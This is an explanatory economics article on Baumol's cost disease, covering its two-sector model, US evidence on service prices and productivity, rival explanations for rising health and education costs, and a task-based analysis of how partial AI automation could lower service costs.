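# Baumol's cost disease, AI automation of services, and the bargaining power of workers

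## How Baumol's cost disease works

Teaching, nursing, legal advice and many other services have grown more expensive relative to manufactured goods for decades. AI systems can now do part of this work. This raises the questions of whether the services will become cheaper, whether customers or firms will keep the savings, and what will happen to the pay and bargaining power of the people who did the work. It also raises the question of whether a society whose workers have lost that power can still decide how companies build and use advanced AI.

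Economists often explain the rising price of services with an idea from the American economist William Baumol. The cost disease, or Baumol effect, is the rise in the relative price of services whose productivity grows slowly, because their wages must keep up with wages elsewhere. Labor productivity is output per hour worked. A baker who goes from making 20 loaves an hour by hand to 60 with a mixer and a bigger oven has tripled it. A relative price is the price of one thing measured against the price of others, which removes the effect of general inflation. If a haircut costs as much as five loaves of bread one year and ten loaves some years later, its relative price in bread has doubled.

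Suppose bakers' output and pay both triple. A loaf costs no more to make than before. If barbers' pay doesn't rise, young people will train as bakers instead, so any barbershop that wants to stay open will have to offer close to a baker's wage. Since a barber still needs half an hour for each haircut, a haircut ends up costing about three times as much.

Small yearly differences in price growth add up. In *Health Care as a Handicraft Industry*, a lecture for the Office of Health Economics in London, Baumol (1995) reported that the price of American doctors' services rose by more than 5.5 percent a year between 1948 and 1992, while consumer prices overall rose by 4 percent a year. Over 44 years, that gap roughly doubled the price after inflation. Health spending per person also outran inflation in Canada, France, West Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. These countries run their health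 systems very differently, so Baumol looked for a common cause.

### From the concert hall to the whole economy

Baumol had found his candidate almost thirty years earlier, while studying orchestras and theaters with William Bowen, another Princeton economist. They wanted to know why performing arts organizations kept spending more than they earned. In *Performing Arts*, Baumol and Bowen (1966) attributed these deficits to the technology of live performance. Output per hour in the American economy had grown by roughly 2 percent a year for half a century, but live performance could not achieve comparable growth because the performer's labor is what the audience pays for. Their best-known illustration, quoted in New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)*, is a 45-minute Schubert quartet. Its four players supply three hours of labor in total, and no one has found a way to get the total much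 lower.

The string quartet has been the standard example ever since, although Baumol varied the music. In 1967 he used a half-hour horn quintet, which takes two and a half hours of labor to perform, and in his 1995 lecture he used Haydn quartets.

The economist Peter Albin, reviewing Baumol and Bowen, worried that the book's many statistics would distract readers from its theory, which he thought applied just as well to live teaching. By then Baumol had published the theory separately in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967), which divided all economic activity into two sectors. In the progressive sector, new techniques, more capital and larger scale raise output per hour year after year. In the stagnant sector, which Baumol first called "nonprogressive", output per hour rises only occasionally.

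Baumol held that whether an activity's productivity grows quickly or slowly depends on what labor does in it, and therefore stays the same for a very long time. This is a stronger claim than that productivity grows faster in some industries than in others. Someone who buys an air conditioner doesn't know or care how many hours of labor went into it, so the manufacturer can cut those hours. But parents care how many pupils share a teacher, and they consider a class of 50 a bad one. In the 1995 lecture, Baumol also attributed slow productivity growth to the difficulty of standardizing some services. A factory can build thousands of identical cars, but a mechanic has to find out what is wrong with each wrecked car before repairing it, and a doctor has to do the same with each patient. His list of such "handicraft" services included health care, education, legal services, policing, repairs, restaurants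 and the post.

Baumol did not think there was a sharp line between work whose productivity rises steadily and work whose productivity does not. A professor who flies from New York to California to give a lecture gets more done per hour than one who takes the train. But switching to planes raises productivity only once, while factories keep becoming more productive.

### The two-sector model

The model in the 1967 paper has two sectors and only one input, labor. Write L₁ and L₂ for the hours worked in the stagnant and the progressive sector, and t for the number of years that have passed. Outputs are then

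Y₁ = a·L₁

Y₂ = b·L₂·e^(rt)

The constants a and b fix how much an hour of work yields at the start. The factor e^(rt) is what steady growth at rate r amounts to after t years, and it appears only in the second line, since an hour of work in the stagnant sector always yields the same. Both sectors pay the same hourly wage, and that wage rises as fast as productivity in the progressive sector:

W(t) = W·e^(rt)

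Because wages are the only cost, the cost of one unit of output is the wage bill divided by the output. For the stagnant sector this gives

C₁ = W·e^(rt)·L₁ / (a·L₁) = (W/a)·e^(rt)

The growth factor stays in the expression, so the cost of a concert or a lesson rises without limit. For the progressive sector,

C₂ = W·e^(rt)·L₂ / (b·L₂·e^(rt)) = W/b

Here the growth factor cancels, and the cost of a car never changes however much car workers earn.

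Dividing one cost by the other gives the relative cost of services:

C₁/C₂ = (b/a)·e^(rt)

The wage cancels out of the relative price. If money wages stayed flat for decades, services would keep the same price and goods would get cheaper, so the relative price would follow the same path as it would if wages rose. The result therefore depends on the two sectors paying the same wage, but not on unions or employers matching pay to productivity.

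If productivity in goods grows at 2 percent a year for 50 years, it rises by a factor of e^(0.02 × 50), or about 2.7. A music lesson that cost as much as one pair of shoes at the start costs as much as 2.7 pairs at the end, although the lesson has not changed.

The cost of a service can rise even when its workers' pay grows more slowly than pay elsewhere. In one variant in Baumol's 1995 lecture, pay grows by 2 percent a year for string players and by 4 percent in the rest of the economy. The cost of a performance still rises by 2 percent a year because the players' productivity does not grow.

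The quantity of services sold depends on how customers respond to the price, and Baumol worked through two cases. In the first, people keep spending the same proportions of their money on services and goods. The ratio of services to goods then shrinks by the factor e^(rt), so after 50 years of 2 percent productivity growth in goods, it falls to 37 percent of its starting value. Baumol concluded that such services tend to decline and may vanish. The algebra supports a weaker conclusion. If spending proportions stay constant, the division of the workforce does too, and the same number of musicians give the same number of concerts while the output of goods grows. Concerts disappear only if audiences spend a falling proportion of their money on them. Some products have declined this way. Baumol's examples were stately houses, hand-worked furniture and clothes made to measure, and he expected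 amateurs to take over part of what professionals could no longer sell.

In the second case society insists on the old mix of services and goods, perhaps because people regard the service as a necessity, or because a government subsidizes it. College was Baumol's example, since families kept paying higher fees for a degree that opened the door to good jobs. A constant mix means that Y₁/Y₂ does not change, and it follows that

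L₁ / (L₂·e^(rt)) = K

for some constant K. Each hour in the progressive sector yields more and more, so keeping the outputs in proportion requires moving workers the other way. If L is the whole workforce, the number left in the progressive sector is

L₂ = L / (1 + K·e^(rt))

The denominator grows for ever, so L₂ approaches zero and almost everyone ends up in the stagnant sector. Total output, meanwhile, grows at the rate

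r / (1 + K·e^(rt))

The economy's growth rate is r multiplied by L₂/L, the fraction of workers still in the progressive sector. Technology there keeps improving at the same pace, but it improves the work of fewer and fewer people, so overall growth falls toward zero.

The table shows an economy that starts with half its workers in each sector, has 2 percent productivity growth in goods, and keeps its mix of output fixed.

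| Years passed | Price of services relative to goods | Workers in the progressive sector | Yearly growth of total output | Output of goods, and of services (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 50% | 1.0% | 1.00 |
| 50 | 2.7 | 27% | 0.5% | 1.46 |
| 100 | 7.4 | 12% | 0.2% | 1.76 |
| 200 | 54.6 | 2% | 0.04% | 1.96 |

Because wages are the only cost, services account for the same share of spending as of employment. That share rises from 50 to 73 percent in the first 50 years.

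Baumol used these results to explain why American cities in the 1960s could not balance their budgets. Schools took most of a city's money, and police, hospitals and social services took much of the rest. All of these services were stagnant. Reform mayors were baffled when cutting waste and corruption did not free enough money. Baumol argued that costs would have risen even under honest and competent management. He concluded that only the federal government could pay the difference.

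### Why a richer society can afford both

Baumol's 1967 paper is gloomy. He later changed his emphasis, and partly credited a handwritten note from the economist Joan Robinson. In a Policy Options article drawn from his 2012 book *The Cost Disease*, he recalls Robinson pointing out that if productivity is rising almost everywhere, almost everything takes less human labor to produce than it used to, and labor is the real cost of things to humanity. He wrote back to agree, but admits that he did not then see how much followed from her point.

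We can check her point in the model by dividing each cost by the wage, which gives the hours someone must work to buy one unit. This stays at 1/a for a service but keeps falling for goods, where it is 1/(b·e^(rt)). After 50 years of 2 percent growth in goods productivity, a person on the average wage works exactly as long as before to pay for the music lesson and 63 percent less for the shoes. The lesson has become more expensive only relative to the shoes. That person can keep buying the same lessons and have money left over, some of which can go toward more lessons.

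Baumol projected in 2012 that if the cost of health care kept growing at the recent rate, it would take 62 percent of the average American's income in 2105, up from 15 percent in 2005. *The Cost Disease*, a commentary on his book on the health policy blog The Incidental Economist, adds that the whole economy is projected to be eight times as large by 2105. The 38 percent left after health care would then be about 3 times the size of the 2005 economy, compared with 85 percent of it in 2005, so people would have roughly three and a half times as much to spend on everything else. In the 1995 lecture, Baumol compared the situation to a car whose steering wheel gets more expensive every year while its other parts get cheaper even faster. Even when the wheel makes up 65 percent of the car's price, nobody who can buy the car would call steering wheels unaffordable. *The Arts in the "New Economy"*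 (Baumol 2006) calls the belief that society must cut back on such services a kind of money illusion.

In the 1995 lecture, Baumol let productivity grow by 2 percent a year for 50 years and said that output of every good and service could rise to more than 3.5 times its starting level, but growth at that rate gives only 2.7 times. More important, these projections hold overall growth steady while workers move into the sector where productivity hardly grows, which his own model rules out. Baumol knew this and called the steady rate a simplification. In the strict 1967 model, with the mix of goods and services fixed, the economy in the table produces more of both every year, but its output can never quite double, because doubling would require every worker to be in services.

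That ceiling goes away, and the consolation survives, if productivity in the stagnant sector grows even slowly, as Baumol thought it did. In a passage from the 2012 book, reproduced in Eastman School of Music's *Baumol's common cold*, he noted that Mozart needed six days to travel from Vienna to Frankfurt for a performance in 1790, and that the same trip now takes six hours. Counting travel, even a quartet performance takes less labor than it did then.

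This is a consolation for society as a whole, but individual people may not share in it. A worker whose pay has lagged behind the average sees the price of medical care or college rise faster than her wage. Baumol accepted this, and warned that a country that fails to act could have plenty of material goods while the services that matter most to a good life become scarce, especially for the poor. Much also depends on taxes, since governments pay for a large part of health care and education. If voters refuse to let that spending grow, the services will get worse even though the country could easily pay for them.

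### What the model takes for granted

Baumol thought only one of his premises was essential, the division of activities into progressive and stagnant ones. He introduced the others mostly to keep the algebra simple, but several of them matter just as much for wages and prices after AI.

The first is that workers can move between sectors. The barber got a raise because he could have become a baker. Economists call this an outside option, meaning what a worker could earn, or an employer could get done, without the other. Baumol's example in the 2012 book, as The Incidental Economist quotes it, is a garbage collector who collects hardly more per hour than she used to. Her employer has to raise her pay anyway, because she might otherwise leave to assemble computers. This requires that those other jobs exist and pay well. If machines assemble the computers and former factory workers are applying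 for her job, her employer has much less reason to give her a raise.

The model also has wages equalize across sectors, and the relative price of services depends on this. If pay in the stagnant sector fell to half of pay in the progressive sector, the relative price of the service would also halve. Baumol considered the extreme case, in which the stagnant sector is cut off from the rest of the labor market and its wages are frozen, and thought it most unlikely. Wages in the stagnant sector can also be higher than elsewhere when a group of workers earns a rent, which is income above what is needed to keep a worker, firm or asset in its present use. A driving instructor who would stay in the job for $30 an hour but earns $40 receives a rent of $10 an hour. Doctors probably earn rents, since licensing makes it harder to enter the profession. Baumol granted in 1995 that such earnings could help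 to explain why American health care was expensive, but not why it kept getting more expensive, and he pointed out that doctors' median real income had slipped between 1975 and 1988. Rents matter a great deal once a machine can do the licensed work, because workers can lose them without leaving their jobs.

The model also assumes that prices follow costs, so there are no profits. Whatever customers pay goes to workers, and the labor share, the part of national income or of an industry's income paid to workers, is always 100 percent. Real firms also have owners. A café that has $1,000 a day left after paying its suppliers, and pays $600 of it in wages, has a labor share of 60 percent. If a better coffee machine raises the $1,000 to $1,500 and wages rise to $750, the labor share falls to 50 percent while the same staff earn 25 percent more. Pay and the labor share can thus move in opposite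 directions. Using a model that assumes competitive markets, Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that a falling labor share accounted for 16 percent of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019.

Baumol's case for affordability must also account for profits. In a post on an earlier chapter, The Incidental Economist observes that a firm whose workers become more productive can raise their wages or cut its prices, and that consumers gain buying power either way. The firm can instead keep the gain as profit for its shareholders.

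The last premise, and the one AI most directly threatens, is that productivity in the service stays stagnant. If it instead grows at a rate s, the relative cost of the service changes by the factor e^((r−s)t). A service that improves at 1 percent a year while goods improve at 2 percent still becomes more expensive relative to goods, but half as fast as if it did not improve at all. A service that improves faster than goods becomes cheaper relative to them. Baumol used history to make the same point, that the disease depends on the gap between the two rates. Before the eighteenth century, productivity hardly grew anywhere, so there was almost no gap and almost no cost disease.

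Baumol did not expect technology to close the gap. Broadcasting had looked like a solution because it greatly enlarged the audience for an hour of music. But as the electronics became cheap, live performance made up a growing share of the cost of a television program, and television costs rose about as fast as those of the theater. In 1967 he had allowed for one exception, in teaching, but he thought only a complete revolution in how people teach would let classes grow much larger without anyone minding.

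## How well the theory fits the record

Baumol's model predicts that prices will rise fastest where productivity grows slowest, and that productivity growth in the whole economy will fall as more people work in stagnant industries. American statistics since the Second World War broadly match both predictions. They also suggest that slow productivity growth is not the only reason health care and education became so expensive.

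### Prices and productivity since 1950

Helland and Tabarrok's *Why Are the Prices So Damn High?* (2019) tracks American consumer prices from 1950 to 2016. The table gives 2016 prices, adjusted for general inflation, with each 1950 price set to 100.

| What people bought | Price in 2016 (1950 = 100) |
|---|---|
| Higher education (tuition and fees) | 586 |
| Elementary and secondary schooling | 534 |
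| Health care | over 300 |
| Law, accounting and other professional services | over 300 |
| Car repair | 175 |
| All services | 157 |
| All consumer goods | 53 |
| New vehicles | about 50 |
| Home appliances | about 14 |

Since 1950, the price of a new car has halved, while the price of a repair has nearly doubled. The only services that became much cheaper were telecommunications, air travel and car rental, which depend mainly on equipment.

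In Baumol's model the relative price of a service grows exactly as much as the productivity gap. Between 1950 and 2010, output per hour in American manufacturing rose about sixfold relative to output per hour in health, education and government services. The figures in the table imply that health care became at least five and a half times as expensive relative to consumer goods, close to the predicted sixfold rise. Schooling became about ten times as expensive, which is more than the productivity gap can explain.

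Nordhaus (2008), in *Baumol's Diseases*, tested the theory on industry data for the whole economy between 1948 and 2001. The relative prices of technologically stagnant industries clearly rose, and their output, adjusted for inflation, fell relative to that of other industries. The economy therefore did not keep the fixed mix of output that leads to the most pessimistic result in Baumol's model.

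Helland and Tabarrok repeated the price test on 139 industries between 1987 and 2016. They measured multifactor productivity, which rises when output grows faster than the combined inputs of labor, equipment, energy, materials and purchased services. Computer makers had large productivity gains and falling prices, while drug makers had falling productivity and rising prices. Across the industries as a group, prices tended to rise more where productivity grew less. Prices rose most in industries that were both in the bottom quarter for productivity growth and in the top quarter for the share of workers with a college education.

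Education matters because wages did not equalize as the model assumes. Between 1960 and 2016 the real incomes of American barbers and bus drivers hardly rose, while those of doctors and nurses tripled. A barber's productivity is as stagnant as a nurse's, but employers elsewhere did not bid up the pay of people with a barber's skills. So for the last half-century the cost disease has mostly affected services that need highly educated workers.

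### The drag on growth

Duernecker, Herrendorf and Valentinyi (2022), in *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease*, tested the second prediction with data on 63 American industries. Multifactor productivity growth in the whole economy is a weighted average of growth in each industry:

g = s₁·g₁ + s₂·g₂ + … + s₆₃·g₆₃

Here g₁ is productivity growth in the first industry and s₁ is that industry's share of national output. The economists calculated g twice, once with the actual shares and once with the shares fixed at their 1948–1952 average. The difference is the drag caused by the shift toward slow-growing industries.

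| Period | Growth with the early postwar mix (% a year) | Actual growth (% a year) | Drag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1949–1959 | 1.08 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 1959–1969 | 1.30 | 1.10 | 0.21 |
| 1969–1979 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 1979–1989 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| 1989–1999 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 1999–2009 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 2009–2019 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Whole period | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.24 |

Without the drag from the shift toward stagnant services, multifactor productivity would have been 18 percent higher in 2019. The slowdown of the 1970s, however, started within industries rather than with the cost disease. Growth fell by about three quarters of a percentage point between the 1960s and the 1970s whether or not the change in industry mix is counted. In the 1980s productivity growth within industries partly recovered, but the shift toward stagnant services more than canceled the improvement.

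In a column for CEPR, a European network of economists, the same three economists compared labor productivity growth in two twenty-year periods. Growth was 0.9 percentage points lower in 1987–2007 than in 1947–1967. If industries had kept their 1947 shares, the gap would have been 0.6 points, so they attribute the other 0.3 points, a third of the slowdown, to the cost disease. The calculation assumes that each industry's productivity would have grown just as fast if fewer people had moved into services.

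Bosworth and Triplett (2003), in *Productivity Measurement Issues in Services Industries*, concluded that "Baumol's Disease has been cured". American labor productivity growth had doubled after 1995, from an average of 1.3 percent a year between 1973 and 1995. They found that it had sped up in 15 of 22 service industries, and that labor productivity in services was now growing as fast as in the economy as a whole. Multifactor productivity growth in services had risen from about zero to 1.4 percent a year. Information technology had helped service productivity to grow, but it explained less of the acceleration because its effect was already visible before 1995.

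The improvement did not last. In the table, growth halves between the 1990s and the following decade, and the drag in that later decade is as large as the remaining growth. Helland and Tabarrok cite an estimate by the economist Dietz Vollrath that the shift between industries cut productivity growth from 0.5 to 0.4 percent a year between 2000 and 2015. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* finds that American prices between 1990 and 2020, including those of health care and education, were also consistent with Baumol's predictions.

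Duernecker and colleagues nevertheless expect a smaller drag in the future. One reason is that goods now make up only about a fifth of the American economy, so few workers are left to move out of goods production. The other is that productivity growth varies across services. It has been fast in air transport, for example, and very slow in restaurants. In their model, households buy more of the services with slow productivity growth as they get richer, but switch to those with fast growth when the price difference widens. If productivity in the slow-growing services grows too slowly, households switch so strongly that their share of the economy shrinks toward zero. Over 60 simulated years, the drag is less than half as large as it was after the war.

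In this growth forecast, services with slow productivity growth still become more expensive, but the economy avoids stagnation because people buy relatively less of them. That is plausible for restaurant meals but harder to imagine for surgery or schooling, since a patient who needs an operation can't replace it with another service.

### What does a hospital produce?

All these results depend on output statistics, and the output of a service is hard to measure. Statisticians usually estimate it by dividing customers' spending by a price index, so they first have to decide what unit of service is being priced.

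Suppose a hospital once charged $20,000 for a heart operation and kept the patient for ten days. It now charges $40,000, adjusted for general inflation, and sends the patient home after five. The price per day in the hospital has risen fourfold, from $2,000 to $8,000, while the price per operation has only doubled. If 96 out of 100 patients now recover, up from 80, the price per recovery has risen by two thirds. If staff hours per patient haven't changed, productivity has halved when measured in hospital days, stayed the same when measured in operations and risen by 20 percent when measured in recoveries.

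Counting days as output would overstate the cost disease, but counting operations can hide it, because an operation that doesn't help the patient still counts as output. Helland and Tabarrok note that the rate of spinal surgery varies by a factor of six across the United States. Differences between patients explain only 10 percent of that variation, and there is no evidence that more surgery leads to better results.

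Mismeasurement is a particular problem for tests that compare prices with productivity across industries. If a price index misses an improvement in health care, it overstates the price increase. Statisticians divide spending by that index to estimate output, so they understate output and productivity too. Health care would then appear to have rising prices and stagnant productivity, as Baumol predicted, even if it had neither. Helland and Tabarrok reply that statisticians have improved their health care indices since an official commission criticized them in 1996. The improved indices show smaller price increases, but nobody thinks that productivity in health care is growing nearly as fast as in manufacturing.

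Changes in who works in each industry can also distort measured productivity growth. *Structural transformation, the mismeasurement of productivity growth, and the cost disease* (Young, 2014) starts from the idea that people tend to choose work they are good at. A growing industry then has to hire people who are less suited to it, while a shrinking one keeps its best workers. The Marginal Revolution post *Is the cost disease of services an illusion?* (2014) gives the example of law and medicine hiring weaker recruits while only the best factory workers keep their jobs. Output per hour would then grow more slowly in services than in factories even if techniques improved equally fast in both.

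To test this, Young needed changes in employment unrelated to an industry's own productivity, so he used changes in defense spending. When the government buys more weapons, the industries that make them hire more people whether or not their techniques have improved. Young found that the average effectiveness of an industry's workers fell substantially as its share of employment rose, although the estimate is imprecise. In Young's 2013 working paper on the same question, productivity by conventional measures grew 0.8 percentage points a year faster in goods than in services in the United States, and 1.4 points faster in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. After the correction, the true gap could be anywhere from 0.5 points in favor of goods to 0.4 points in favor of services.

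Martin Shu tested Young's argument by tracking individual American workers. If Young is right, people who leave manufacturing for a service should be worse at the new job than those already there, and earn less. Shu (2021) found this in public services but not in business services, where the newcomers earned more than average. Between 1989 and 2019, changes in who worked where accounted for about 17 percent of measured productivity growth in manufacturing and business services, and for about 52 percent of the measured decline in public services. Large gaps between sectors remained after correcting for these changes. Shu's later journal article, *Selection, Structural Transformation, and the Cost Disease of Services*, concludes that this kind of selection contributes little to the cost disease overall. Selection still seems to matter in public services, where it makes productivity look worse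 than it is.

### Rival explanations for health care and education

Even if productivity in hospitals and schools is stagnant, something else may be pushing up their prices. AI can make a service more productive, but that removes only the part of the price increase that slow productivity causes.

Economists have proposed several other causes of rising prices in health care and education. Licensing rules and a fixed number of training places limit how many people can become doctors. Governments and insurers pay much of the bill, so high prices deter patients and students less. Some critics call the combination of subsidies and limited supply "cost disease socialism". Hospitals and colleges may employ more administrators than they need, or face so little competition that they can charge more. Each cause should produce a different pattern in the data.

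| Cause | What the record should show |
|---|---|
| Slow productivity growth | Prices rise as the productivity gap widens, in all rich countries and under any kind of ownership |
| Limits on supply | Prices and pay are lower where the rules are looser |
| Subsidized demand | Prices rise when subsidies expand, and rise less for similar services that customers pay for themselves |
| Administrative growth | Administration takes up a growing part of spending |
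| Market power | Profit margins grow, and prices rise most where competition weakens |

Helland and Tabarrok argue that slow productivity growth is the main cause of rising education costs. Costs have risen steadily for about a century in public schools, nonprofit colleges and for-profit colleges. Critics blame waste in public schools on a lack of competition and waste in colleges on too much, as when campuses compete to build better gyms. It would be odd if opposite conditions had produced similar growth in costs.

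The evidence for administrative growth is weak in education. Administration stayed at about 16 percent of spending at American public colleges from 1980 to 2014. The share spent on buildings and equipment, which should include the climbing walls that politicians criticize, fell from 9 to about 7 percent. Public schools have spent a little over half their money on instructional staff since 1950. They had 25 percent more staff per pupil in 2007 than in 1980 but spent twice as much per pupil, so most of the increase came from higher costs per member of staff.

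Administration could explain some of the rise in health spending, but it can't be the main cause. An American doctor with an office practice needs 2.2 administrative workers, twice as many as a Canadian doctor. But Helland and Tabarrok calculate that if administration took 10 percent of spending in 1950, when spending was about $1,000 per person, and all other costs have since doubled, administration would now have to take 82 percent of the $10,000 spent per person. Malpractice payments are much too small to matter, at 0.12 percent of health spending.

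Growth in health spending per person slowed from 6.2 percent a year in the 1960s to less than 2 percent as hospitals merged. If monopolies were behind the rise in spending, growth should have sped up. Across industries, prices rose slightly more where the four largest firms gained market share, but oil and coal products and tobacco accounted for the whole effect. This cross-industry test could easily miss market power in health care, however, because it uses national market shares, and patients usually choose among hospitals near home.

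The evidence on supply limits has a similar gap. Helland and Tabarrok found almost no relationship between price increases and the amount of federal regulation in an industry. But states license doctors, so the measure leaves out the rules that matter most here. The United States has fewer doctors per person than most European countries and pays them more, as one would expect if it restricted their numbers. Helland and Tabarrok answer that all highly skilled people earn more in America. They also point out that the number of doctors per person has more than doubled since 1960, which is hard to reconcile with an ever tighter limit on supply.

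Subsidies are the most serious rival explanation for rising service prices. Helland and Tabarrok argue that if regulation or waste had raised prices, people would have bought less. Americans instead bought more, with more teachers per pupil and more doctors and nurses per person. Baumol's theory allows for this, because incomes rise along with the prices of services. New York's subways fit the pattern expected from regulation or waste. Building a line in large American cities costs 2 to 10 times as much as in other rich countries, and New York's passengers still depend on century-old tunnels. Helland and Tabarrok attribute these costs to union contracts and legal obstacles, not to the cost disease.

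Subsidies also raise both prices and purchases. The economist Bryan Caplan, in Econlib's *Why the Prices Are So Damn High*, accepts the facts but argues that government spending greatly amplified the Baumol effect. If governments had spent much less on health and education, he argues, these industries would have hired fewer people and their wages would have risen less. In the two-sector model, extra hiring cannot raise wages, because employers can always attract more workers at the going wage. It could raise them if trained workers are scarce, and health care and education employ so many graduates that their hiring probably affects what graduates earn everywhere. Caplan (2019), in *Gratis and Extravagance*, also questions the comparison between public and private schools, because nearly all schools of both kinds are nonprofit and their managers have similarly weak reasons to cut costs.

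Some evidence suggests that subsidies play a role. Another post on Econlib, an economics website, compares medical care in general with plastic surgery, which patients often pay for themselves. The price of plastic surgery rose by 32 percent while consumer prices rose by 47 percent, so it became cheaper in real terms. Medical costs in general rose far more. Plastic surgeons could work in other branches of medicine, so Baumol's theory alone would not predict such a large difference unless their techniques improved faster. Veterinarians' incomes are also suggestive, since they doubled in real terms while doctors' tripled. Veterinarians have similar skills to doctors, but few of their customers have insurance.

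International comparisons give the theory mixed support. In *Tabarrok and the Baumol effect, reconsidered*, Kling proposed that subsidized demand and restricted supply explain rising costs, but acknowledged that health spending has risen at about the same rate in most rich countries, and that bad policy is unlikely to be the cause in all of them. Kling then noted that patients in most of these countries pay only a small part of the bill themselves, so the policies may not differ much. According to Helland and Tabarrok, health spending per person is 1.4 percent higher in a country whose income per person is 1 percent higher. In the United States it has grown by 2.4 percent for each 1 percent of income growth. The Baumol effect most likely explains the common trend, while other causes, such as subsidies and restricted supply, may explain the additional growth in the United States. Better evidence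 would come from comparing prices before and after a subsidy expands, or between states that let nurses do different amounts of doctors' work.

### The figures to 2026

Recent productivity statistics do not show the usual gap between goods and services. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026), output per hour rose in 15 of 30 selected American service industries and 39 of 80 manufacturing industries in 2025. Changes in the service industries ranged from a gain of 12.9 percent in software publishing to a fall of 10.8 percent in wired telecommunications. In 2024, output per hour rose in 20 of 31 selected service industries.

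The picture is similar over a longer period. Between late 2019 and the third quarter of 2025, output per hour grew 0.3 percent a year in manufacturing and 2.0 percent a year in the nonfarm business sector (most private firms outside farming), according to the Productivity Institute's *Q3 2025 US productivity rebounds*. Manufacturing is part of that sector, so productivity in the rest of it, which is mostly services, must have grown faster than 2.0 percent a year. Official figures reported in Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4* show a gain of 2.1 percent for the whole sector in 2025.

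Firms' costs, and therefore their prices, depend on how fast pay grows relative to productivity. Since late 2019, unit labor cost, which is what employers pay workers for each unit of output, has risen by 3.7 percent a year in manufacturing and 2.9 percent a year in the business sector as a whole. If that continued, American services would tend to become cheaper relative to American manufactured goods, mainly because manufacturing productivity had stopped growing. Services have not become cheaper to produce in absolute terms, because unit labor costs rose in 24 of the 30 service industries in 2025 and in 25 of 31 the year before.

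The business sector also excludes government and nonprofit institutions that serve households. The figures that look best therefore omit public schools, most universities and many hospitals, the services in which Baumol expected the disease to last longest.

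## What happens when AI does only part of a service

Schools and hospitals pay people to do many different things. A teacher explains fractions, marks homework, writes to parents and notices when a child has stopped talking to friends. AI can do some of these tasks well and others badly or not at all. Whether it will make teaching cheaper, and for how long, depends on how the tasks depend on one another.

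Economists study partial automation with a model that divides the production of a good or service into tasks, each done by a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. The elasticity of substitution between tasks measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Suppose marking becomes half as expensive relative to teaching. If the elasticity between the two tasks is 1, schools use twice as much marking for each hour of teaching, and marking takes the same share of spending as before. If the elasticity is 0.3, they use only 23 percent more, and spending on marking falls by 38 percent relative to spending on teaching. If it is zero, schools need the two tasks in fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs one frame and two wheels, so they use no more marking for each hour of teaching than before.

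Most economists who apply the model to AI put the elasticity of substitution between tasks below 1. Each task is then a weak link that limits the whole output, because nobody can skip it or replace it with more of another task. For example, perfect marking does not make up for a missing teacher. The economist Michael Kremer developed a version of this idea in 1993 and named it after the O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

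The history of computers supports a low elasticity of substitution between tasks. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share of business income should have grown. But *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) shows that the share of American business income going to computers rose from 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Their model sets the elasticity between tasks at 0.3. Within a single task, it lets a machine replace a person completely, so the elasticity between labor and AI is infinite.

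### A single saving

Suppose a private tutor charges $100 for a weekly lesson. Teaching takes an hour, and preparing exercises, marking and writing to parents take another hour and a half, all at $40 an hour. If each lesson needs these tasks in fixed proportions and AI does everything except the teaching at no cost, the cost of a lesson falls by 60 percent, to $40.

After that, the cost disease continues as before. If wages and productivity in goods both grow by 2 percent a year, goods keep their old price, while after t years the lesson costs

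40·e^(0.02t)

This reaches $100 when e^(0.02t) equals 2.5, which takes about 46 years. Without AI the lesson would by then cost $250, so parents pay 60 percent less. But the price of a lesson relative to goods is back where it started, and it is still rising by 2 percent a year. The airplane had a similar effect on the cost of Baumol's traveling professor, lowering it once without stopping its rise.

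In general, if AI takes over a fraction a of a service's cost and wages grow at rate g, the service's relative price returns to its old level after −ln(1−a)/g years. The table uses 2 percent annual wage growth.

| Part of the cost that AI takes over | Cost right afterwards (before = 100) | Years until the old relative price returns |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 11 |
| 40% | 60 | 26 |
| 60% | 40 | 46 |
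| 80% | 20 | 80 |
| 90% | 10 | 115 |
| 95% | 5 | 150 |

Raising automation from 90 to 95 percent delays the return by 35 years, as much as automating the first 50 percent does, because both steps halve the remaining human work.

The 46-year figure also depends on the example's other assumptions. If the AI costs $5 a lesson, the old price returns after 43 years. If the tutor can save some teaching time by using more of the free exercises and marking (an elasticity between tasks of 0.3 instead of zero), the lesson's cost falls to $27 and takes 65 years to return to its old level. The growth rate matters most. At 0.3 percent a year, the pace of American manufacturing productivity since 2019, the old relative price would take about three centuries to return.

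The tutor may also use some of the saved time to teach longer. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American think tank, objects to treating a job as a fixed list of tasks that AI removes one by one, because the remaining tasks can expand and new ones can appear. If the tutor now teaches for an hour and a half, the lesson costs $60 and the pupil gets more for it. Part of the saving has gone into quality, which price statistics often miss.

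The order of the work also matters. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps, in which neighboring steps done by AI can run as one chain. Suppose AI writes a pupil's exercises and marks them, but the tutor has to type up the answers in between. Once AI can also read the pupil's handwriting, the whole sequence runs without interruption. A small improvement in AI can therefore save a lot of time, and a firm may give AI a step that a person does better in order to join two chains.

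### What a lasting cure would take

A lesson's cost is the hourly wage w multiplied by h, the hours of human work it needs. The cost grows at the rate at which wages grow, minus the rate at which h shrinks. It stays level only if

h(t) = h₀·e^(−gt)

where h₀ is the human work at the start and g is again the growth of wages. The work left to people has to keep shrinking as fast as wages grow. With wages growing by 2 percent a year, it has to halve every 35 years. The tutor's remaining hour would have to fall to 49 minutes after ten years, 22 minutes after fifty and 8 minutes after a hundred. Parents would probably object long before that, as they do to very large classes.

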